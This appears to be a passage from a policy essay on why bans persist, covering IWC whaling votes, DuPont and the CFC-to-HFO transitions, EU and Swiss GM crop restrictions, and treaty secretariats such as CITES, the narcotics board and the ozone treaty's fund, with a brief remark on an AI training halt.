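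Iceland is different because whalers and tourists used the same waters. Commercial whale-watching trips began there in the 1990s, when nobody was hunting. The operators' association, IceWhale, later campaigned with IFAW to discourage tourists from eating whale meat. In 2017 the fisheries minister enlarged the area closed to whaling in Faxaflói, the bay outside Reykjavík, and a minke whaling company complained that its boats now had to sail farther out at greater cost. The complaint and the closure are better evidence that the two trades were in conflict than that the operators influenced the minister. The closure had little effect on Hvalur, which hunts fin whales in deeper water.

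At the IWC, governments make the whale-watching industry's case more visibly than firms do. The IWC has a strategic plan for whale watching and a handbook on managing it, which New Zealand praised at Lima. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in 2016 that the proposal by Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay for a South Atlantic sanctuary included a plan to develop the economies of coastal communities. Tourism gives these governments a reason to protect whales even if no company asks them to.

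### What the votes show

Support for the sanctuary is a rough guide to support for the moratorium. The table lists three votes on the sanctuary, the 1982 vote on the moratorium, and a 2006 vote on a declaration that called the moratorium unnecessary. The last column shows how many votes would have blocked a repeal at the same turnout.

| Year | Subject | Pro-protection votes | Pro-whaling votes | Abstentions | Votes needed to block repeal |
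|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Moratorium | 25 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 2006 | St Kitts and Nevis Declaration | 32 | 33 | 1 | 17 |
| 2016 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 38 | 24 | 2 | 16 |
| 2018 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 39 | 25 | 3 | 17 |
| 2024 | South Atlantic sanctuary | 40 | 14 | 3 | 14 |

The whaling side did best in 2006, when a declaration proposed by Japan and several other countries passed by one vote. It committed the IWC to "normalizing" its functions, meaning that the IWC should manage hunting again. But the declaration was a resolution, which needs only a simple majority and cannot lift the moratorium. At the same turnout, repeal would have needed 49 votes, 16 more than Japan's side had.

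Japan spent years recruiting allies to the IWC, and opponents of whaling had also gained from new members in the years around 1982. Japan once won a simple majority this way but never came close to repealing the moratorium. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, in *Distorting Global Governance* (2001), examined how both sides used IWC membership to gain votes. Smith and colleagues cite later work by Kevin Stringer on small states that trade their votes for economic benefits from members with an interest in the outcome.

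The clearest recent test of the moratorium came in 2018 at Florianópolis in Brazil, where Japan proposed a package that would have allowed commercial whaling again. The package got 27 votes, with 41 against, and needed 51 to pass. The meeting also adopted the Florianópolis Declaration, which reaffirmed the importance of keeping the moratorium. But the moratorium's defenders could not extend protection. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that a proposed whale sanctuary got 39 votes, with 25 against, which was too few to pass.

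Six years later, at Lima, they came much closer. Stanway's *South Atlantic whale sanctuary plan blocked at international meeting* reported 40 votes for the sanctuary and 14 against, or 74 per cent in favour. Humane Society International's *Bitter disappointment as pro-whaling nations at IWC block South Atlantic whale sanctuary* put the shortfall at "one or two votes". Both numbers are defensible, because the proposal would have passed if one opponent had changed sides or if two abstaining states had voted yes.

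The margin widened mainly because opposition had fallen by 11 votes since 2018, while support had grown by only one. Japan's departure accounts for one of those 11. Some of the other missing opponents may have been unable to attend or vote. Visa problems kept away some delegates from developing countries, including the IWC's chair, from Guinea, and only 57 governments had voting rights by the day of the vote. The 14 opponents were Norway and a group of Caribbean and West African countries, according to EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

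At the Lima meeting, Antigua and Barbuda also proposed overturning the moratorium but withdrew the proposal before a vote. A group of African countries dropped a resolution declaring whaling a source of food security. Hürriyet Daily News' *Plan to overturn commercial whaling moratorium sinks in Peru* quotes a campaigner who saw the proposals as a sign of Japan's continuing influence. The meeting instead adopted a European Union resolution supporting the moratorium. Iceland abstained, as The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling* (2024) reported, and OceanCare welcomed the abstention as a sign of change.

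In Hobart in 2026, Antigua and Barbuda tried again, with Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo as co-sponsors. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that Grenada withdrew the resolution, although it had not sponsored it. The sanctuary proposal failed again, by four votes. Rhein-Zeitung reported that Greenpeace pointed to the absence of two supporters, Finland and Luxembourg, but their votes would not have closed the gap. Alberts also reports that all 89 members attended, which conflicts with Greenpeace's account.

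At Hobart, Switzerland withdrew a resolution to protect dolphins and small whales, although the campaign group Pro Wildlife had expected it to pass easily. Greenpeace says that hunters kill more than 100,000 of these animals a year, and the moratorium doesn't protect them. The defenders won resolutions on strandings, ship strikes and the trade in fish maw (dried swim bladders). These address other threats to whales and dolphins and don't change the hunting rules.

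### What the ban added

In 1982, defenders of the whaling ban had 2.8 times the votes needed to block a repeal. The ratio fell to 1.9 in 2006 and was 2.9 in 2024, when several opponents were missing. The lack of steady growth suggests that the ban did not steadily create its own defenders. It has lasted because it began with a large surplus of votes and a voting rule that protects it. Campaign groups may have helped to preserve that surplus, but there is no sign in the votes that they enlarged it.

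Governments may also oppose whaling for reasons other than pressure from campaigners. Britain has had no Antarctic whaling fleet since the 1960s, so it gives up little by opposing whaling. It can also support this popular cause cheaply. Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, a British government announcement, reports that Britain chaired the IWC's conservation and scientific committees for two years and gave £150,000 towards a database of stranded whales and dolphins.

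The strongest evidence that the ban gained defenders comes from countries that once hunted whales. Brazil voted against the moratorium in 1982, and Peru lodged an objection to it. Both stopped whaling in the mid-1980s. Brazil first proposed the South Atlantic whale sanctuary in 1998, and Peru hosted the IWC's 2024 meeting, where its vice minister of foreign affairs called the IWC vital to the conservation and sustainable management of whales. Other things changed in both countries over those decades, so the ban may not have been the main cause. Campaign groups and tourism may also have helped change the two governments' positions, but once whaling ended, neither country had working whalers to argue against them.

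## Competing industries that profit from a ban

Most campaign groups that defend the whaling moratorium could survive its end, as could most whale-watching firms. A company that sells a substitute for a banned product usually has more to lose, because the ban brings it customers who would otherwise buy something cheaper. The best-known account of such companies is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which the economist Yandle wrote while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator.

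### Bootleggers and Baptists

The theory's name comes from American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed their legal competitors every Sunday. Yandle noticed something similar in the late 1970s, when he reviewed proposed regulations for the federal government. He expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove expensive rules, but some were afraid he would succeed.

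A follow-up article, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), explains why a rule lasts longer when both moral advocates and firms support it. The advocates give politicians a reason they can state in public. The firms, which attract much less attention, supply money from the profits they expect the rule to bring. Yandle argues that neither contribution is enough without the other. The advocates also watch for violations, which protects the firms' profits at no cost to the firms. But the two groups' aims differ somewhat, since bootleggers gained from a ban on legal Sunday sales but would have lost their customers under a ban on Sunday drinking.

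In one of Yandle's examples, a company profited from a restriction that also applied to it. In the early 1990s, rules to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of American federal forest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose so sharply that its profit for one quarter was 81 per cent higher than a year earlier. Weyerhaeuser also paid biologists to search for owl habitat on land it didn't own, which is better evidence of an attempt to benefit from the rules than the rise in profit is.

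Almost any rule raises somebody's income, so a company's profit from a ban does not show that the company helped create or keep it. Yandle himself wrote that bootleggers and Baptists are "everywhere" once one knows the theory, which makes the theory hard to test. Better evidence of a profit motive would be a company changing its position when its own products changed, or rivals without a substitute opposing the ban. A company that wants the profit can also be expected to break with the campaigners as soon as their next demand threatens its new product. Whether the company influenced the decision is a separate question, which records of meetings and payments can help answer.

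### How CFC producers became sellers of substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol sprays and foam, and to clean electronic parts. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, defended CFCs. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company helped to fund research, asked the government to wait for the results and warned that more than 200,000 Americans worked in industries connected with CFCs.

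DuPont lost most of the American aerosol market because consumer brands dropped CFCs and federal agencies then restricted nonessential aerosol uses. American CFC plants were left with too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

DuPont had also been looking for substitutes. It spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Dialogue Earth reports that in 1980 it patented a process for making HFC-134a, which later became the leading alternative to CFCs. But the substitutes it had found were either too toxic or too expensive. As long as CFCs were legal, customers had no reason to pay more for something else, and DuPont stopped funding the research.

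In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 scientists at DuPont, which made CFCs, concluded that growing production of the chemicals would cause significant ozone loss, while officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency called for an 85 per cent cut. That September DuPont endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required production of the main CFCs to fall by half by 2000. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

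Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont saw a chance to replace a poor business with a better one. Producers expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs. At five times the price, a company could lose four-fifths of its sales volume and still earn the same revenue, although its costs would also be higher. Customers were unlikely to resist, since the coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's price. Few competitors could afford the new plants, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A treaty, unlike an American law, would also bind European producers.

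DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. That could well be true, since Maxwell and Briscoe date the commercial choice to 1986. According to Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, the same people were in charge throughout, so new management does not explain the change. Smith's chronology also shows that the CFC patents had run out in the 1940s, which counts against some observers' suspicion that expiring patents were behind it. The science, the threat of a strict American law and the prospect of profit all favoured the same decision in 1986, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

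The dispute over HCFCs is more informative because DuPont's interests there conflicted with the campaigners' aims. HCFCs are relatives of CFCs that also damage the ozone layer, but less. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future CFC demand with them. When environmental groups proposed a ban on many HCFCs in 1990, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. A year later it urged the EPA to end CFCs sooner. At treaty negotiations in Copenhagen in 1992, the United States won permission to use HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030. Falkner credits this outcome largely to lobbying by American chemical firms and the refrigeration industry. DuPont did have an environmental argument, which was that customers would keep using CFCs if they couldn't get HCFCs. But it wanted faster limits on its old product than on its new one,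 much as Yandle's theory predicts.

The restrained industry and the competing industry were therefore largely the same firms. This is the main difference from whaling, where the companies had no substitute to sell. CFCs also brought in only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and about 0.5 per cent of the revenue of Hoechst, the largest German producer. The big producers could move their chemists and customers to the new products, which left no large, separate CFC industry to campaign for repeal. Smaller producers lost out, especially in developing countries, though a fund under the treaty was meant to help those countries convert.

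### Why the ban did not guarantee the new market

The chemical companies gained less than they had hoped. They expected electronics manufacturers to wait for a substitute for CFC-113, a cleaning solvent and the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, but several switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to make circuit boards that needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. European aerosol makers adopted hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs and did not harm ozone.

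Greenpeace helped to create a competitor to the chemical firms. In 1992 it persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 the technology had 90 per cent of the German household market, which badly damaged Hoechst's plans to sell HFCs. Hydrocarbon refrigerators failed in North America, partly because American safety rules kept them out. The chemical firms' substitutes remained dominant in large commercial refrigeration.

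The ban moved too fast for some customers. American car makers had 140 million vehicles on the road whose air conditioning needed CFCs, and DuPont planned to stop producing them in 1994. After the car makers lobbied for an exemption, the government asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year. By then the CFC makers were more eager to end production than some of their customers were. Falkner still concludes that the chemical firms did not control the process and that the treaty was a second-best result for them. They had fought regulation for over ten years and paid heavily to switch, and Congress had imposed a windfall tax on the profits from scarce CFCs.

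### The same firms and limits on HFCs

HFCs don't harm the ozone layer, but many of them are powerful greenhouse gases. HFOs, a newer family of coolants meant to replace them, have a much smaller effect on the climate. When the EPA restricted some uses of HFCs, the producers Mexichem Fluor and Arkema challenged the rule in court. Chemours, which took over DuPont's coolant business in 2015, joined the case on the EPA's side, as did its American competitor Honeywell.

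An appeals court struck down the main part of the rule in August 2017. Honeywell and Chemours then wrote to the head of the EPA that American firms had invested well over $1 billion in HFOs and that the decision threatened this business (*Meeting request; Mexichem Fluor v. EPA*). According to the Climate Litigation Database, in June 2018 they asked the Supreme Court to restore the rule. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, filed its own petition on the same side. The EPA, by then under a new administration, opposed the companies' appeal.

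This looks like the alliance Yandle described, with companies and campaigners asking the same court for the same limits. But the companies did not want the lowest possible emissions. The Intercept (2018) reported, using records released by the EPA, that Chemours' chief executive had met the agency's head in May 2017. The company wanted help in promoting HFOs and holding off alternatives that were better for the environment. In December 2023 it asked the appeals court to review a new set of HFC restrictions (*Petition for Review*, 2023). Some of those limits may have been low enough to favour coolants that Chemours did not sell, such as carbon dioxide.

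| Year | Rule under discussion | Position of DuPont, later Chemours | Product it hoped to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–80 | American limits on CFCs | Opposed | CFCs |
| 1986–88 | International limits, then an end to CFCs | Supported | HCFCs and HFCs |
| 1990–92 | Early limits on HCFCs | Opposed | HCFCs |
| 1991 | Faster end to CFCs | Supported | HCFCs and HFCs |
| 2017–18 | American limits on HFCs | Defended in court | HFOs |
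| 2023 | New American limits on uses of HFCs | Challenged in court | HFOs and blends that contain them |

Congress settled the question of the EPA's authority in December 2020 with a law that reduces the supply of HFCs step by step. Courthouse News reported that the main trade group for air-conditioning and refrigeration manufacturers had joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in asking the EPA for such a reduction.

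In May 2026 the EPA loosened part of the system. Its 2023 rule would have limited coolants in new supermarket refrigeration to a global warming potential of 150 or 300, meaning they could warm the climate at most 150 or 300 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. After food retailers complained about costs and the supply of substitutes, the EPA postponed those limits to 2032 and set an interim limit of 1,400, according to National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). The agency expects the changes to save $976 million, mostly for supermarkets, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026).

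American manufacturers and environmental groups both went to court over the HFC rollback. In August industry groups asked the judges to hurry, arguing that the delay harmed companies that had already invested to comply, as Cheuk reported in *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* (2026). This is a clear case of policy feedback. The companies invested because the government had announced a limit, and the investment gave them a reason to defend it.

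Wholesalers and contractors sued as well. HARDI (2026), the wholesalers' association, pointed out that the law keeps reducing the supply of HFCs while the new rule lets supermarkets use more of them. It cited the EPA's own forecast that this would raise coolant prices by 12 to 24 per cent by 2029. Yet HARDI supported another part of the rule, which allows contractors to install air conditioners already in stock that use an older HFC blend. Its members wanted strict limits on supermarkets and an exemption for their own inventory, which is the kind of interest in a rule's details that Yandle told his readers to look for.

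The public case for the limits has also changed with the government. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), an account by a former regulatory official, found that which moral arguments succeed varies greatly between administrations. Honeywell and Chemours stressed American industry and innovation in 2017. The headline of Chemnick's *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (2026) suggests that the dispute had by then become a test of the president's promise to support American manufacturing. The companies can change their argument more easily than an environmental group can, but they still lost in the appeals court in 2017 and failed to stop the EPA in 2026. Supermarkets are an organised interest too, and they had almost a billion dollars at stake.

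### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

Farmers have planted genetically modified (GM) crops commercially since 1996. From October 1998 to May 2004 the European Union approved no new ones. The freeze was informal. Five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The freeze ended when the European Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn, but approvals to grow GM crops stayed rare. Fresco wrote in *The GMO Stalemate in Europe*, an editorial in *Science*, that more than a dozen crops were stuck in the approval process, some for years. By 2010 farmers were growing GM crops on 148 million hectares worldwide, but on only about 0.1 per cent of Europe's farmland.

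The agricultural economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman have argued that European pesticide makers gained from Europe's resistance to GM crops. Some GM crops produce a substance that kills insects, so farmers who plant them spray less. Companies such as Bayer, BASF and the Swiss firm Syngenta earned a great deal from pesticides, while the American firm Monsanto led the market in GM seeds. Restrictions in Europe protected the pesticide makers' existing sales and gave them little reason to fight for GM crops. *The Political Economy of Biotechnology* (2015), a later article by Zilberman, Graff and colleagues, argues more broadly that the rules on GM crops depend on the political power of groups with conflicting interests.

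The argument explains the absence of a strong lobby for GM crops better than it explains active support for the restrictions. The same pesticide companies were developing GM crops and applying for permission to sell them. GM crops don't always reduce pesticide sales, either, since Monsanto designed many of its seeds to survive its own weedkiller so that farmers would buy both. The best test came in 2018, when Bayer, a supposed opponent of GM seeds, became their largest seller by buying Monsanto. European restrictions on the older GM crops stayed in place, which suggests that they no longer depended on pesticide makers' support, if they ever had.

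*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* instead attributes Europe's restrictions to European governments' new approach to regulating risk in general. American regulators treated GM crops much as European regulators had treated new technologies in the 1970s, working closely with industry and giving campaigners little access. On this account, the restrictions did not depend on support from a competing industry.

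Retailers and organic farmers had clearer reasons to want GM crops kept out. Several British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand foods in the late 1990s, and German food companies can use a label that certifies products as free of genetic engineering. Once a retailer has promised its customers GM-free food, it needs suppliers who can deliver it. Organic rules forbid GM crops, so a farmer whose harvest picks up GM pollen may lose the higher organic price. But organic farmers could still sell organic food if their neighbours planted GM maize, and the contrast might even attract customers. The restrictions mainly spare them the cost of testing and of keeping crops apart.

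Meanwhile, companies that wanted to sell GM crops in Europe gave up. In 2010, after waiting more than a decade, BASF received approval for a GM potato grown for industrial starch. Two years later it announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant-science business from Germany to North Carolina and stop developing GM crops meant only for European farmers. It blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. In 2013 Monsanto dropped most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

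These departures took jobs and lobbying power out of Europe, but they did not shrink the industry as a whole. BASF kept some of its research in Europe, and in 2018 it bought a large seed business, including GM varieties, from Bayer. A regional ban can push an industry elsewhere without destroying the expertise it would need to return.

### Switzerland and the newer techniques

In November 2005, 55.7 per cent of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing GM crops, against the government's advice. Farmers' organisations campaigned for it alongside environmental and consumer groups. Parliament has extended the ban five times, most recently to the end of 2030.

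Swiss farmers have high costs and compete with cheaper imports, so they benefit from a national reputation for GM-free food. They lose little from the ban, since few existing GM varieties suit small Alpine farms. Syngenta, which is based in Basel, also loses little, because it can do research in Switzerland and sell GM seeds abroad. Weak opposition may therefore explain the ban's repeated extensions as much as strong support does.

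Gene editing, a newer set of techniques that can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, has brought the seed industry back into the argument. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM rules covered such plants, and in 2023 the European Commission proposed to exempt many of them. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version, which went to both for formal approval in 2026. It exempts plants whose changes could also have come from conventional breeding, but not plants edited to tolerate weedkillers.

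Seed companies, the main European farmers' lobby and many plant scientists supported looser rules for gene-edited plants. Organic producers, GM-free food companies, environmental groups and a minority of governments, including Austria and Hungary, opposed them. The opponents won some protections, including labels on seed and a continued ban on gene-edited plants in organic farming. They did not get labels on food, so the GM-free sector will find it harder to tell customers how its products differ. Twenty years of restrictions had given that sector a stake in the rules, but not enough power to stop governments from loosening them for a new technology.

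### When a competing industry becomes a lasting defender

The first condition is that a usable substitute exists, or that a company is confident it can produce one. DuPont knew of several possible replacements for CFCs in 1980 but still opposed limits because it could not sell the replacements at a profit. It began to support limits when regulation seemed likely to create a market for them. Whaling companies never had the option of profiting from a substitute in this way. Vegetable oil had already displaced whale oil, so its makers did not need a ban to keep their customers.

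The gain must also go to a small number of firms. Fewer than six large companies expected to supply most of the CFC substitutes, so each had a reason to pay for its own lobbying. Organic farmers are numerous and each gains only a little from the restrictions on GM crops, so they depend on associations to represent them, as whale-watching firms do.

Finally, a company must lose its gain if the ban is lifted. HFO makers meet this condition as long as older coolants are cheaper and factories can still produce them. Organic farmers meet it only in part. A company stops caring about the ban once its substitute becomes cheap enough to compete without help or, as Yandle noted, once the technology that a rule protects becomes obsolete. This did not matter much with CFCs, because producers had closed their plants and owners had gradually replaced their old refrigerators and cars, so hardly anyone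 still wanted the banned product.

A competing industry that meets all three conditions can still lose, as the HFO makers did in 2026. But its interest in defending the ban does not depend on public concern about the original problem. It will defend the ban only in the form that suits its product, and it will oppose campaigners who ask for more. An AI halt would gain this kind of support only if some firm could sell a substitute for the systems nobody was allowed to train.

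## Treaty secretariats and other bodies that administer a ban

The people who administer a ban have a steadier interest in keeping it than companies that sell a substitute, because governments pay them only as long as the treaty seems to need administering. A treaty's secretariat, its permanent staff, can't vote, but it writes many of the papers that delegates read, and a delegate from a small country may have little time to read anything else.

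The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international organisations have authority of their own, beyond serving as tools of the states that founded them. Governments defer to the staff because the staff seem impartial and know the subject well. This lets the staff decide classifications, such as who counts as a refugee, that affect what governments have to do. One of the book's cases is the UN refugee agency, which governments founded in 1950 with a three-year mandate focused on people displaced in Europe. Its staff helped expand that mandate to cover refugees worldwide.

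*Managers of Global Change* (2009), edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, compared nine environmental bodies, including the secretariats of the ozone and climate treaties. It examined their influence on what governments know, how they negotiate, and what they can carry out. That influence varied widely and tended to be weak where a problem was expensive and politically sensitive. The climate secretariat, for example, kept to a narrow technical role because powerful member states wanted nothing more from it. If that pattern holds for bans, staff will have the least influence over those an industry would gain most from repealing.

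Under these theories, staff could defend a ban by shaping the agenda, presenting evidence in a way that favours caution, training national officials whose jobs then depend on the rules, or paying countries to comply. Any such defence is easiest to see when a government tries to loosen the ban.

The bodies that administer bans differ greatly in size. The nuclear-test-ban organisation's 2026 budget is $139.31 million, according to CTBTO's *The Organization*. *An Update on the 2023-24 IWC Budget*, by Zerbini, Porter and Staniland, puts the whaling secretariat's running costs at about £2.9 million over two years, enough for an office and perhaps twenty people.

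| Body | Staff and money | What it takes to loosen the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling Commission secretariat | About £1.4 million a year in running costs | Three-quarters of the votes |
| CITES secretariat (wildlife trade) | Budget raised by 6.98% for 2026–28 | Two-thirds of the votes |
| International Narcotics Control Board | 13 elected experts, served by UN staff in Vienna | A simple majority of a 53-state commission to reschedule cannabis |
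| Multilateral Fund (ozone treaty) | $695 million to distribute in 2027–29 | Two-thirds, with majorities among both developed and developing countries |
| Nuclear-test-ban organisation | Over 300 staff; $139 million in 2026 | No vote, because the treaty is not in force |

### The whaling secretariat's other work

Members' contributions to the International Whaling Commission (IWC) rose by only 2 per cent in total between 2013 and 2021, and Zerbini and colleagues warned that the IWC would become insolvent in 2025 if it did not balance its budget. In 2021 the members agreed to put its headquarters near Cambridge up for sale. The IWC's *CO2443 Workplan action 2024 by Consensus* (2024) records increases in contributions of 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, and provisional increases of 5 per cent a year for 2027 and 2028.

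The IWC has taken on more work unrelated to hunting. Since 2012 it has trained more than 1,700 people from 43 countries to free whales from fishing gear, according to International Whaling Commission (2025), a progress report to the United Nations. It also advises governments on strandings, ship strikes and underwater noise. Defra reports that the number of active conservation plans for particular whale and dolphin populations doubled to ten in the two years before the Hobart meeting.

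The staff don't seem to have been the main cause of this expansion, although Barnett and Finnemore would predict it. The IWC's budget committee blamed the commission's shortage of money partly on member states, which kept adopting resolutions that created work while freezing their own contributions. The secretariat did hire a half-time coordinator whose duties include fundraising. Campaigners have also supported the organisation. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported that the Animal Welfare Institute pledged £40,000 to the IWC, about 2 per cent of a year's income, and Wildlife and Countryside Link (2024), a coalition of British groups, urged the government to keep supporting the secretariat.

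The new work gives the secretariat less reason to defend the moratorium, because whales would still get caught in nets if commercial hunting resumed. A legal hunt would also add work, since someone would have to set catch limits and inspect the boats. In Lima in 2024, OceanCare complained that the governments that wanted to resume whaling were unwilling to pay for such controls.

The secretariat was neutral at Lima, as far as the record shows. The IWC's assistance fund helped pay for delegates from five countries to attend, including Palau, which then offered to co-sponsor the resolution aimed at lifting the moratorium. The acting chair, an Australian official, made the procedural decisions, including a ruling that members behind on their contributions could still attend and vote. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the European Union stressed the importance of the secretariat's neutrality,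 so even governments that support the ban did not ask the staff to campaign for it.

The IWC's Scientific Committee removed one obstacle to lifting the whaling ban by developing a method for setting safe catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. When member states declined to adopt it in 1993, the committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The IWC endorsed the procedure a year later, but member states would not use it without an inspection scheme, and talks on that scheme broke down in 2007.

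### CITES and ivory

CITES members banned the international ivory trade in 1989. Eugène Lapointe, then head of the secretariat, opposed the ban and preferred export quotas, which his staff already administered. He later founded the IWMC World Conservation Trust, which spoke at Lima in favour of the resolution to lift the whaling moratorium. If staff defend whatever keeps them busy, they have at least as much reason to defend a regulated trade as a ban.

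The secretariat has since carried out whatever its members decided. In 1999 and 2008 they let several southern African countries sell a total of about 150 tonnes of stockpiled ivory, and the staff supervised the sales. At the 2025 conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, Namibia asked to sell more than 44 tonnes of ivory from elephants that had died naturally or that officials had killed as problem animals. Namibian Sun's *CITES raises concerns over Namibia’s ivory trade proposal* reports that the secretariat pointed out gaps in the plan and warned that the sale might not meet all the required precautions.

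Botswana, Japan and China supported Namibia's proposal, while the European Union, Kenya and Senegal were among those opposed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Steynberg and Smit, in *CITES votes no to Namibia's ivory, rhino horn trade proposal*, report 22 votes in favour, 81 against and 14 abstentions. Namibia needed 69 of the 103 votes cast for or against. The proposal would also have lost by a wide margin under a simple majority rule, so neither the two-thirds rule nor the secretariat's assessment is likely to have decided the outcome. The ballot was secret, so there is no way to check which delegates the assessment persuaded.

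The CITES secretariat doesn't need the ivory ban for its budget either. Down To Earth's *CITES CoP20* reported that the members, meeting in Samarkand, added 77 species to the treaty's lists and raised the budget by 6.98 per cent. One delegate complained that even the larger budget would not cover all the work the members had ordered, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

### The narcotics board and cannabis

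The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors whether governments comply with the UN drug treaties, has been much more outspoken than either wildlife secretariat. When Uruguay legalised cannabis in 2013, the board's president accused the government of acting like a pirate. The board also criticised Canada's legalisation in 2018. It has no power to make either country change course, and neither did.

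A different group of experts recommended loosening the rules. The World Health Organization's drug dependence committee concluded in 2018 that cannabis was less harmful than the other substances in Schedule IV, the 1961 drug convention's strictest category, which includes heroin. Health Policy Watch's *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs Approves WHO Recommendation* quotes the committee's finding that cannabis preparations also had therapeutic potential. In January 2019 the WHO sent eight recommendations to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the 53-state body that decides such questions.

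The commission postponed the vote twice. In between, it met with the WHO, the INCB and the UN drugs office to answer members' questions, according to UNODC's *Press Statement* (2020). These meetings gave the agencies' staff a chance to influence the outcome, but the strongest documented resistance came from the Russian government. IDPC (2020), a report by a network of drug policy reform groups, found that Russia was especially active in challenging the recommendations.

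In December 2020 the commission voted 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from Schedule IV, as UN News reported in *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*. Cannabis had been there for 59 years. The 1961 convention required only a simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule like that of CITES, the change would have needed 35 votes, eight more than it received.

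The vote loosened one rule on expert advice but left the central prohibition in place. Cannabis is still in Schedule I, so governments that have joined the convention must restrict it to medical and scientific use. Transnational Institute's *UN green lights medicinal cannabis but fails to challenge colonial legacy* criticises the WHO committee for never recommending its removal from that schedule, even though the committee found cannabis less harmful than most other drugs there.

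The board had little to lose from the vote. It checks governments' yearly estimates of how much of each narcotic they need for medicine, so a growing medical cannabis trade gives it more to check. CND monitor's *U.N. Cannabis scheduling vote* (2022) notes that the board's international work on cannabis continued after the vote.

### The ozone treaty's fund

The Multilateral Fund has the best means of creating defenders for a treaty because it pays them. It helps developing countries replace the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricts. Governments set its budget every three years, and it grew from $160 million for 1991–93 to $510 million for 1994–96, according to the Fund's figures. The money pays for converting factories, training technicians, and running national offices that license imports and report under the treaty. These offices give officials in well over a hundred countries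 a professional stake in the treaty's survival.

KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals that damage ozone. That could have left the Fund with little to do, but in 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced many of the older coolants. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage plans for HFCs in 91 countries, worth $174.5 million. The staff gained from the new task, but governments, campaigners and some chemical companies also wanted it, so the staff's interest alone can't explain why the treaty was extended.

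A better test of their influence came in Kigali in November 2026, when governments negotiated the Fund's next budget. The Ozone Secretariat, a separate office that serves the treaty's meetings, had on its own initiative written a briefing on the amendment's achievements, after inviting governments to comment on a draft. Its head, Meg Seki, told delegates they should preserve the treaty's institutional capacity. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that a panel of technical experts had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. Governments had asked for this estimate and set its terms, which limited how far anyone could use it to promote a larger Fund.

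The governments settled on $695 million. According to Ozone Secretariat figures, only $360 million of this was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years. The total was 28 per cent below the record $965 million for 2024–26 and little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. The governments also agreed to try shortening one of their 2027 meetings from five days to four.

The unspent money had probably weakened the case for a larger budget. A year earlier, the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) had urged the Fund to spend more, arguing that underspending was a missed opportunity rather than prudence. The expert panel also expects the need for funding to fall to between $600 million and $700 million by 2033–35. If the Fund succeeds, it will have fewer factories to convert and a weaker case for asking donors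 for money.

### The test-ban organisation

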